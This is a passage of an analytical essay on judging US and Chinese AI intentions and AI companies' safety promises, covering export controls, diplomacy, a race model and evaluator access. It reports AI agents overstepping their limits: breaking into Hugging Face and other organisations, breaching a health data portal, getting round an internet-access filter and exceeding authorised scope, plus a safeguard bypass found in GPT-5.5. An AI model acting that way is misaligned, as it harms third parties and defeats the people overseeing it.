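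The American and Chinese militaries are both adopting AI, but only the American one publishes much about it. The Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for the 2026 fiscal year. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. China publishes no comparable budget. In 2025 Reuters examined Chinese patents, research papers and procurement records, and found that the Chinese military was seeking systems that used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

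Glaser's test compares a country's build-up with what it needs for security. By that test, the American build-up looks more excessive than China's. The United States has oceans on two sides and a much larger nuclear arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and China about 600. China therefore has more to fear from AI that could find its missile launchers. But private companies supply most of the American money, and they would spend much of it even if China had no AI industry, so their data centres are weak evidence of the US government's aims.

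### What each government says it wants

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI, and predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's AI standards and gain economically and militarily. Its proposals are more ordinary, and include cutting regulation, speeding up permits for data centres, selling American AI to allies, enforcing export controls and funding research into how to control AI systems. A Chinese general might read "dominance" as a threat, even though a company might use the word to mean market share.

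The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had already gone further in 2024, when it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable people. The commission can only advise Congress, so its recommendation, like Brzezinski's memoranda to Carter, shows that some influential people wanted such a program but not that the government had decided on one.

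The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is better evidence because it contains orders. The armed forces must be able to use the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and must treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment (alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend). Like Morland's build-up, the strategy may reveal more about what the Pentagon thinks of AI than about its plans for a rival.

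China's main domestic AI policy is "AI Plus", a programme to spread the use of AI through industry, science, consumer goods and public services. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for it in August 2025. They aim for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents in key areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet these targets without building the most powerful model. But Beijing also has a goal, set in a 2017 plan, of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

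Abroad, China presents itself as a supporter of common rules. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 gives the United Nations a large role, and China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. A year later, according to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. These steps would suit a peaceful China, but they would also suit an ambitious China that was behind in AI, because international rules would constrain the leader most.

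Chinese military writers have worried for years about falling behind in AI. Elsa Kania, an American analyst, reported in 2017 that Chinese strategists treated the victories of AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, as a turning point. Some of them expected a "battlefield singularity", in which combat would become too fast for human commanders. Patell and Guest note that Chinese strategists also linked AlphaGo to American state power. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, that the Chinese military still lagged far behind the leading militaries, and that the United States was intensifying competition among major powers.

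The fear in these texts is probably genuine, since officers who write about their own weaknesses have little reason to invent them. It is harder to tell whether Chinese officers fear that American AI would help the United States attack China, or only that it would help the United States stop China from taking Taiwan.

### Conflicts that don't depend on AI

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy, as its territory. A 2005 Chinese law authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or peaceful unification becomes impossible. The United States supplies Taiwan with defensive weapons under a 1979 law. Successive presidents have mostly left unclear whether they would fight to defend it.

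China describes Taiwan as the unfinished business of a civil war and American arms sales as foreign interference. The United States says it is protecting the status quo, which neither side should change by force.

China would almost certainly still want Taiwan even if the United States could not hurt China, because Chinese leaders treat the island as a question of sovereignty and not only as a possible enemy base. The two countries therefore have a real conflict of interest over Taiwan. China has not invaded, but a decisive advantage in AI could remove most of the risk of invading.

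The American interest in Taiwan is harder to classify. If the United States did not fear China, it might care less about who governed the island, though it would probably still sympathise with a democracy and want reliable access to the island's factories, which make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

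The two governments describe this dispute differently. The White House fact sheet on Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing did not mention Taiwan, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals*. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, China reported that Trump had said the United States "does not support" Taiwanese independence. That is Washington's usual wording, but Beijing would have preferred "opposes", according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan*.

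Neither country does well on Tang's other test, which is how a state treats countries that can't threaten it. Chinese coastguard ships have used water cannon against Philippine vessels in waters where an international tribunal rejected China's claims in 2016. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, and Trump has repeatedly said that he wants the United States to own Greenland. Officials on both sides can defend such conduct by saying that the rival might use the smaller country's territory.

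So both countries belong in the undetermined cell of the table of fear and conflict, where safety, gain or both would explain a build-up.

### Disputes about AI itself

The United States announced broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. It said it wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons and surveillance. A month earlier Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The Chinese foreign ministry answered that Washington was abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony.

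Both accounts have some merit. Advanced chips have military uses, and a government that feared China would want to withhold them. But Sullivan's aim set no upper limit on the American lead, so China could not tell from it how large a lead would make the United States feel safe. A lead large enough to satisfy a very anxious United States would also suit a greedy one.

American policy has since alternated between loosening and tightening. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and a few months later it allowed them again. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 if the government received 25% of the revenue. In November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. The Treasury and the National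 Security Council wrote the new rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

Domestic politics partly explained the rule's timing, as critics were accusing the Commerce Department of being too lax. A Chinese analyst who read the rule as part of a long-term plan for confrontation might be overestimating how consistent Washington's policy was.

China has not rushed to buy the chips it can. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that there was a "paucity" of H200 orders, which he put down to China's efforts to build its own chips. Chinese commentators quoted in Asia Times say that American restrictions only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. A country whose supply had been cut off and restored within a few months would have good reason to want to make its own chips, whatever it meant to do with them.

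The two sides also argue over copying through distillation, in which a developer sends large numbers of questions to another company's model and trains its own on the answers. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making the accusation. Chinese officials generally reject such accusations and describe American measures as suppressing Chinese companies.

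Even if Chinese companies have distilled American models, that is very little evidence of China's motives. A company that is behind saves money by copying, and a government that feared the leading country would welcome this. But distillation gives American companies a reason to hide their best models, and if they do, outsiders will know less about what the United States has.

### Is China racing for dominance?

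On one reading, China is racing to build superintelligence first and would use it to dominate. Supporters of this view can point to China's 2017 AI plan, its drive to make its own chips and the ambitions of its companies. In September 2025, for example, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence.

This reading fits poorly with the small number of H200 orders. A government in a sprint would probably take every good chip it could get, even while building its own. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing is sprinting, and that the chance of China buying few H200s is 30% if it is sprinting and 60% if it has a slower plan. Seeing few orders should lower the observer's estimate of a sprint to 25%. It should not fall much further, because Bessent has a stake in the account he gives and Chinese companies may have got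 chips by other routes.

The openness of Chinese developers also doesn't fit the reading. Rendall and colleagues say that the secrecy of the nuclear arms race is not yet visible in AI, and several leading Chinese companies let anyone download their models. This evidence is also limited, because companies that are behind can win users by giving models away, and might stop once they are ahead.

Rendall and colleagues instead favour the view that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They draw on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who calls the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks some of these people believe the story and others may be inflating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies.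 On this view, China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy and catch up where it is behind, as AI Plus suggests.

That fits China's published policy better, but a programme for factories and hospitals doesn't explain why the armed forces want AI for combat. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument also concerns where the story came from, but self-interested people can exaggerate a threat that is partly real. A government planning a secret project would also try to look much as China does now.

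China might also be holding back only because it lacks the chips to race, or because its leaders don't believe in superintelligence, and either could change. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could change Chinese minds, which would be the kind of spiral Kydd describes.

Whether China is racing to build superintelligence does not show whether its aims are defensive or aggressive. China could ignore superintelligence and still use ordinary AI to take Taiwan, or it could race because it feared what the United States would do with a monopoly.

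### Does the United States want security or primacy?

On the security reading, the fears that Americans express are their real motive. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Chinese models were dangerous and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more careful case in 2024. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could give up some of it by slowing down at the critical moment to make sure that its systems were under control.

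Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes both that China would not start a preventive war to stop the United States from getting so far ahead and that Washington would want to use its lead to work on safety when the time came. They find little sign of that willingness in an administration that talks of "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about alignment.

American officials don't describe their fears very accurately either. Bessent claimed that any AI-based attack "that you see" comes from Chinese models, yet some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved American ones. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia blamed an OpenAI agent for breaching a government health data portal. Bessent may have been careless or making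 a case for American laboratories.

The American lead is the hardest fact to reconcile with the security reading. Trump said in November that the United States was "leading in AI by a lot", and a state that is far ahead has less need to hurry. But the lead may be less secure than he suggests. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

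If the United States wants primacy, meaning a lasting position above every rival, then the language of dominance, the refusal to slow down and Sullivan's unlimited lead all make sense. Trump, whose administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, said in November that "whoever wins SI wins." A state seeking primacy could also sell H200s to China, although the sales strengthen the one country that could prevent that primacy. Its reasoning could be that of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who argued in July 2025 that selling less advanced chips would keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

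Financial motives explain some US behavior better than concern for security or the pursuit of primacy. Trump told Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation of AI, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and he asked for a share of Nvidia's revenue from China.

Cold War history is also evidence against treating primacy as a fixed American aim. Patell and Guest point out that the United States sometimes structured its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war against the Soviet Union. The governments that did so accepted being vulnerable, but it is unclear whether the present one would. They also made those choices when the Soviet Union already had weapons that the United States could not destroy.

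The best explanation is probably that American leaders want a permanent lead and sincerely believe it would make them safe. This would still alarm a peaceful China, because the United States would not be content with any level of Chinese capability. If Chinese leaders also think being second is unsafe, the two countries are in what Jervis calls a deep security dilemma, which better information would not resolve.

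### The agreement of September 2026

In late September 2026 Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the next exchange is scheduled for November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

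The agreement to hold talks is weak evidence of peaceful aims, because neither side gave up a chip, a model or a weapon. Suppose a security seeker would agree to such talks with probability 0.9 and an aggressor with probability 0.8. An observer who thought either government 30% likely to be an aggressor should then lower that estimate only to 28%. The agreement also wasn't entirely new. Beijing had confirmed a formal AI dialogue in May (South China Morning Post, 2026), and the two countries' trade negotiators had held talks on AI shortly before Xi arrived (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

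The two governments use different names for their AI dialogue. In Washington it is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and in the Chinese text it is the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the term doesn't appear in Xinhua's list of outcomes.

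Trump likes the phrase and applies it to AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean that the talks are about systems beyond human ability, nor does the Chinese name show that Beijing refuses to discuss such systems. But a difference in words can hide a difference in substance. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, found one after the May summit, when both governments announced a relationship of "strategic stability". Washington used the phrase to present a set of practical deals, and Beijing used it to present a doctrine. Officials might discover only during a dangerous incident that they disagree about what the channel is for.

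The United States and China have said little about how their communication channel for AI incidents would work. The White House gave no starting date, no list of incidents that would justify a call and no account of what each side would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident had to be before one government told the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested the example of an accidental AI cyber-attack that shut down a hospital.

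The first real use of the channel would be stronger evidence of defensive intent than the agreement itself. A government that reported an accident in one of its laboratories would embarrass itself and reveal something about its capabilities. It would also give up the option of denying responsibility, which an aggressor planning attacks would want to keep.

Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods for keeping AI under control, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They say this would signal cooperative intentions. It would make everyone safer, but it is a weak signal. As they acknowledge, no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so an aggressor would share such methods too.

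### From Washington to Shenzhen

More meetings and restrictions followed in the autumn. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. But he warned against illusions about their differences, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The new chip rule came six days later.

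Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. If China accepts this description, the agreement extends a November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

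The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Xinhua report in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That phrase could refer to safety research as easily as to weapons. Outlook India notes that Beijing's published account contained no binding AI agreement.

Even a clear promise would be hard to check. Nobody has defined a "major" military action, and a software update could let a drone fleet choose its own targets. The promise is compatible with the Autonomous Warfare Command, as long as a person approves each large operation. An aggressor could also keep the promise, since most aggressors would want to decide for themselves when to start a war.

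A Chinese analyst could use Trump's other remarks to support almost any theory of American intentions. He spoke of "joint guardrails" with China and of moderate regulation for safety. But Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that in his speech at the Shenzhen summit he said the United States opposed any globalist regulation that might control or restrain the technology.

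Xi said in September that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and not guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. The proposal is less generous than it sounds, because China is the country that would gain from access to the other's chips and models.

In Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they held hands and hugged, and that they expected to meet again in Miami in December. But the American constitution requires Trump to leave office by January 2029, and an AI lead built before then would pass to a successor whom neither man can be sure of choosing.

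### What would change the assessment

The most worrying discovery about China would be a large secret training project under military control, especially if Beijing took the best engineers away from commercial work to staff it. That would be hard to reconcile with a policy of spreading AI through the economy. It would be even more worrying alongside preparations that only an attack on Taiwan would require, such as a rapid build-up of landing ships and blood supplies near the coast. If China got much better chips and still put most of them to civilian use, that would greatly weaken the argument that it holds back only because it has to.

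A US crash programme of the kind the 2024 commission wanted would be a bad but ambiguous sign, since frightened governments also start crash programmes. AI projects designed to find Chinese submarines and mobile missile launchers would be a worse sign, because they would threaten China's deterrent. Washington could signal defensive aims by stating what lead it would consider large enough and then relaxing some controls once it had that lead, since a state that wanted primacy would not consider any lead large enough.

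An offer to freeze the size of both countries' largest training runs at present levels, with inspections that each trusted, would test both governments at once. The United States would stay ahead under the freeze, so fear of China would not easily explain an American refusal. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the United States is an aggressor, and that an aggressor in its position would refuse 80% of the time and a security seeker 30% of the time. An American refusal would then raise the observer's estimate from 30% to 53%.

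China would be agreeing to stay behind, which even a peaceful government might find intolerable. If a security seeker in China's position would refuse with probability 0.7 and an aggressor with probability 0.9, a refusal would raise the estimated probability that China is an aggressor to only 36%. If either country accepted, the estimate for that country would fall to between 11% and 13%.

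## AI companies and their safety commitments

An agreement to freeze training runs would mostly constrain companies, since they do most of the training. Some already promise restraint without a treaty. An observer can ask how much those promises would hinder a company that meant to dominate, just as Kestria asks about Morland's promises.

### The fear behind OpenAI

Before OpenAI existed, its founders were already privately pointing to a less careful rival. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In 2016 Musk told colleagues at OpenAI that DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, was causing him "extreme mental stress". The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

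Like Brzezinski's memoranda to Carter, Altman's email was private but meant to persuade. He was trying to win over Musk, who was rich and already feared DeepMind, so he had a reason to mention Google. The founders also had other motives. In 2017 they argued about who would control a planned for-profit company. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that his terms could give him sole control of AGI, which he feared DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, would gain. In private notes from the same year, Brockman asked himself what would get him to a billion dollars.

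The trial in spring 2026 mostly went over known events. But Zvi points out in *AI #167*, an issue of his AI newsletter, that the witnesses were now under oath, which makes their accounts more reliable.

Fear of a careless rival can also create more rivals. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic has argued that it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to less careful ones. Musk started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. All of these founders spoke of safety, and the laboratory that Altman and Musk had worried about is now one of five.

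### What courts, investors and staff reveal

Courts can make a company's founders testify, which they can't do with Morland's ministers. A company that sells shares also has to tell investors about its risks, and buyers can sue over false statements, so lying in a prospectus is riskier than lying in a blog post. Anthropic repeatedly warned investors before its November 2026 share offering that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

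Employees can speak out while they still work at a company or after they leave. In July 2026, more than 1,290 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that the companies were racing to automate AI research faster than anyone could handle. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Zvi reports in *AI #179 Part 1* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed it and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so resigning probably cost him money.

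Companies are also subject to governments, which makes their restraint harder to interpret. According to Zvi, the White House had vetoed wider access to Anthropic's Mythos model by May 2026, so a company that holds back a model may be obeying an order. States are free to agree to slow down, but competing companies that agree to hold back their products could break antitrust law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses this risk. The lack of a pact between companies is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than the lack of one between states.

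Companies can still hide a great deal. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a way round its safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the problem was fixed.

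### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) uses a simple game to show how competition between AI teams could lead to disaster even if every team would rather avoid one.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

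If n teams choose the same safety level s, and none knows any team's capability, including its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Here s is the probability that the winner's AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, so a larger μ means that cutting safety helps less. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, where e is the enmity between teams, so the team gains εse/μ. The cut also makes its AI riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n, because it already had a 1/n chance of winning. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

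Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, a disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, more knowledge of each other's capabilities. If every team's capability is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, and its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. With the same enmity and a lead of 1, it can be completely safe.

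Adding teams can also lower the chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With a μ of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 5% to 4%.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. A windfall clause, a promise to share extreme profits from AI, might also reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same race model to firms. A firm that expected a share of its rival's profits would have less reason to cut corners to win.

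Other models have bleaker outcomes. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the possible catastrophe is. Roughly, a firm that waits will suffer anyway if its rival causes the catastrophe, so a larger catastrophe gives it no extra reason to wait. Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, find that states pause once they fear loss of control enough.

Given these models, an observer should be slower to condemn a company that cuts safety when a rival catches up, since an ordinary team would do the same. In these models, openness is also a problem because outsiders need to know how fast a company is moving to check its promises, but rivals can use the same information to decide how much care they can take without falling behind.

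### Four ways to read a promise

A company might promise restraint for at least four reasons, and each predicts different conduct:

| Reading | What the company would do |
|---|---|
| Sincere restraint | Accept real losses, sometimes when no rival follows, and let outsiders check |
| Marketing | Make loud, cheap promises, often near a product launch or share sale, and drop them once they cost money |
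| A bid to shape regulation | Ask for laws that burden others more than itself, and for protection from stricter ones |
| A hold on rivals | Ask for limits while it is ahead, and prefer limits that preserve its lead |

Critics have voiced each of these suspicions. Quartz wrote that an earlier essay by Amodei read partly as a "positioning statement". Transformer's *Going in blind* reports that in February 2026, after Anthropic ran advertisements mocking OpenAI, Altman called Anthropic an "authoritarian company" that wanted to write the rules itself. Chinese state media have accused Amodei of trying to hold China back.

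A single promise can be interpreted in several ways. In the race model, the leading team can be careful with the least risk of losing. A company that calls for restraint while it is ahead may be trying to preserve its lead, or it may have always wanted restraint and only now be able to risk it.

### The quarrel of 2023

An early attempt to interpret such behaviour caused trouble inside OpenAI. Helen Toner, an OpenAI board member who also worked at CSET, co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, CSET's October 2023 brief on costly signals. The brief contrasted OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar. It counted the delay as an instalment cost, and as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

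Altman objected to Toner, a board member, criticising the company in public. Axios (2023) cites reports that the brief was one source of tension between him and the board, which dismissed him that November. He returned within days after an outcry from employees, and Toner left the board. His objection suggests that companies care how outsiders judge their safety, so breaking a public promise would do them at least some harm.

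Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that Anthropic had delayed the first Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. The delay was probably expensive, since ChatGPT became a household name in the meantime. But the explanation is Anthropic's own, and a young company may have other reasons to hold back a product. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic didn't want to start a race. Because it ended after a rival launched, it is very little evidence that Anthropic would drop out of a race already under way.

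### Scoring companies on their promises

In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani checked how well 16 companies had kept the eight voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. They turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on its public disclosures. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average score for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

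This method measures what companies disclose more than what they do. A company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about its security gets a zero, and one that describes weak security in detail may score higher.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and five others, including Meta and xAI, got a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

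Neither exercise covers the 2026 promises. High scores are also weak evidence of restraint, because a company with purely commercial aims would keep many of the promises anyway.

### Two decisions in February 2026

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. Anthropic pledged to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

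The old pledge was easy for Anthropic to keep while its models were far from the thresholds, but they were now getting close. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 earlier that month, its tests could no longer clearly rule out that the model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The company surveyed 16 of its employees and decided that the model probably couldn't. Transformer notes that OpenAI released a competing model within the hour.

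If Anthropic's pledge was marketing, we would expect the company to drop it when keeping it was about to become expensive, and it did. But a company that built AI only out of fear would also be reluctant to stop while others carried on. The new rule even resembles the race model, where the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. We therefore can't infer much about Anthropic's motives from the dropped pledge, but it shows that outsiders can't rely on a promise that a company can rewrite on its own.

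The same week, Anthropic kept a different promise when it had much more to lose. The Pentagon wanted it to lift its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. The refusal may have won Anthropic some admirers, but a company that only wanted publicity could have found a safer way to get it. Anthropic also held firm publicly while a rival took the business.

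Soon afterwards, a memo leaked in which Amodei expressed disdain for Altman. Fortune (2026) linked it to an old worry that AI safety would depend on the rivalries of the few people who run the companies. In the race model's terms, enmity between the two leading teams was high.

### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI paused some of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Zvi reports that OpenAI took about a week to realise what the agents had done, and that it permanently shut down the model involved. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it also paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September another agent got round a filter meant to limit its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most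 capable models.

Anthropic had accidents too. That summer it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Both companies lost computing time by pausing, and neither waited for the other to act. But even a company that cared only about profit would want to stop its agents from attacking strangers, since it could lose customers and face lawsuits. If a company that cared about safety would pause after such an accident with probability 0.95, and one that cared only about profit with probability 0.8, a pause would be weak evidence of which kind a company was. An observer who had thought the two equally likely would, after seeing a pause, put the chance that the company cared about safety at just 54%. Outside groups, including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated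 the July attack, but OpenAI decided for itself when to resume training.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision cost OpenAI sales of a new flagship, but only briefly. It released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it presented as nearly as good as Astra (Zvi, *AI #188*), and by late November it had also released GPT-6.2 Astra (Zvi, *AI #196*). OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait as well, because few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

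### Who agreed to pace the frontier

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) called for AI companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. It proposed three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do regardless of what its rivals did. The second was for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law hindered such agreements. The third was to try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

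Amodei argues that the second step, in which everyone slows down together, would give companies time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is again a Stag Hunt, so a company can sincerely want such a deal and still refuse to slow down alone.

Altman agreed and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk also endorsed the idea but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If they did, outsiders would know even less about how fast AI was advancing.

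Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that AI companies didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported that month. He had almost nothing to lose by agreeing with Amodei, so his dissent was probably sincere. Meta was also behind the leading companies, so it had reason to oppose limits that would keep it there.

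Two weeks later Meta signed the White House accord on AI safety anyway, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding". Companies that disagreed about slowing down all signed it, so readers can infer almost nothing about a company from its signature. The accord may be more useful as permission for the companies to coordinate. Zvi says it gave them the go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards, although Seul and colleagues were still writing about the antitrust risks in November.

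### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators was more specific, so outsiders can compare it with what the company did. In October it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions without revealing the redacted material. Earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

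Jacob Krell, a security consultant, says six people can't audit a company like Anthropic because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents (quoted in Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Zvi thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). By early December, OpenAI had announced what Zvi calls "at least some form of embedded evaluators" (*AI #197*).

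These limits are weak evidence of bad faith, as Morland's refusal to admit inspectors would be. The arrangement still seems to be among the better evidence of restraint, because METR could expose a company that was lying. The evidence would be stronger if someone other than Anthropic chose the evaluators.

METR had already begun a separate review at Anthropic's invitation. In November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly with the help of AI. Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

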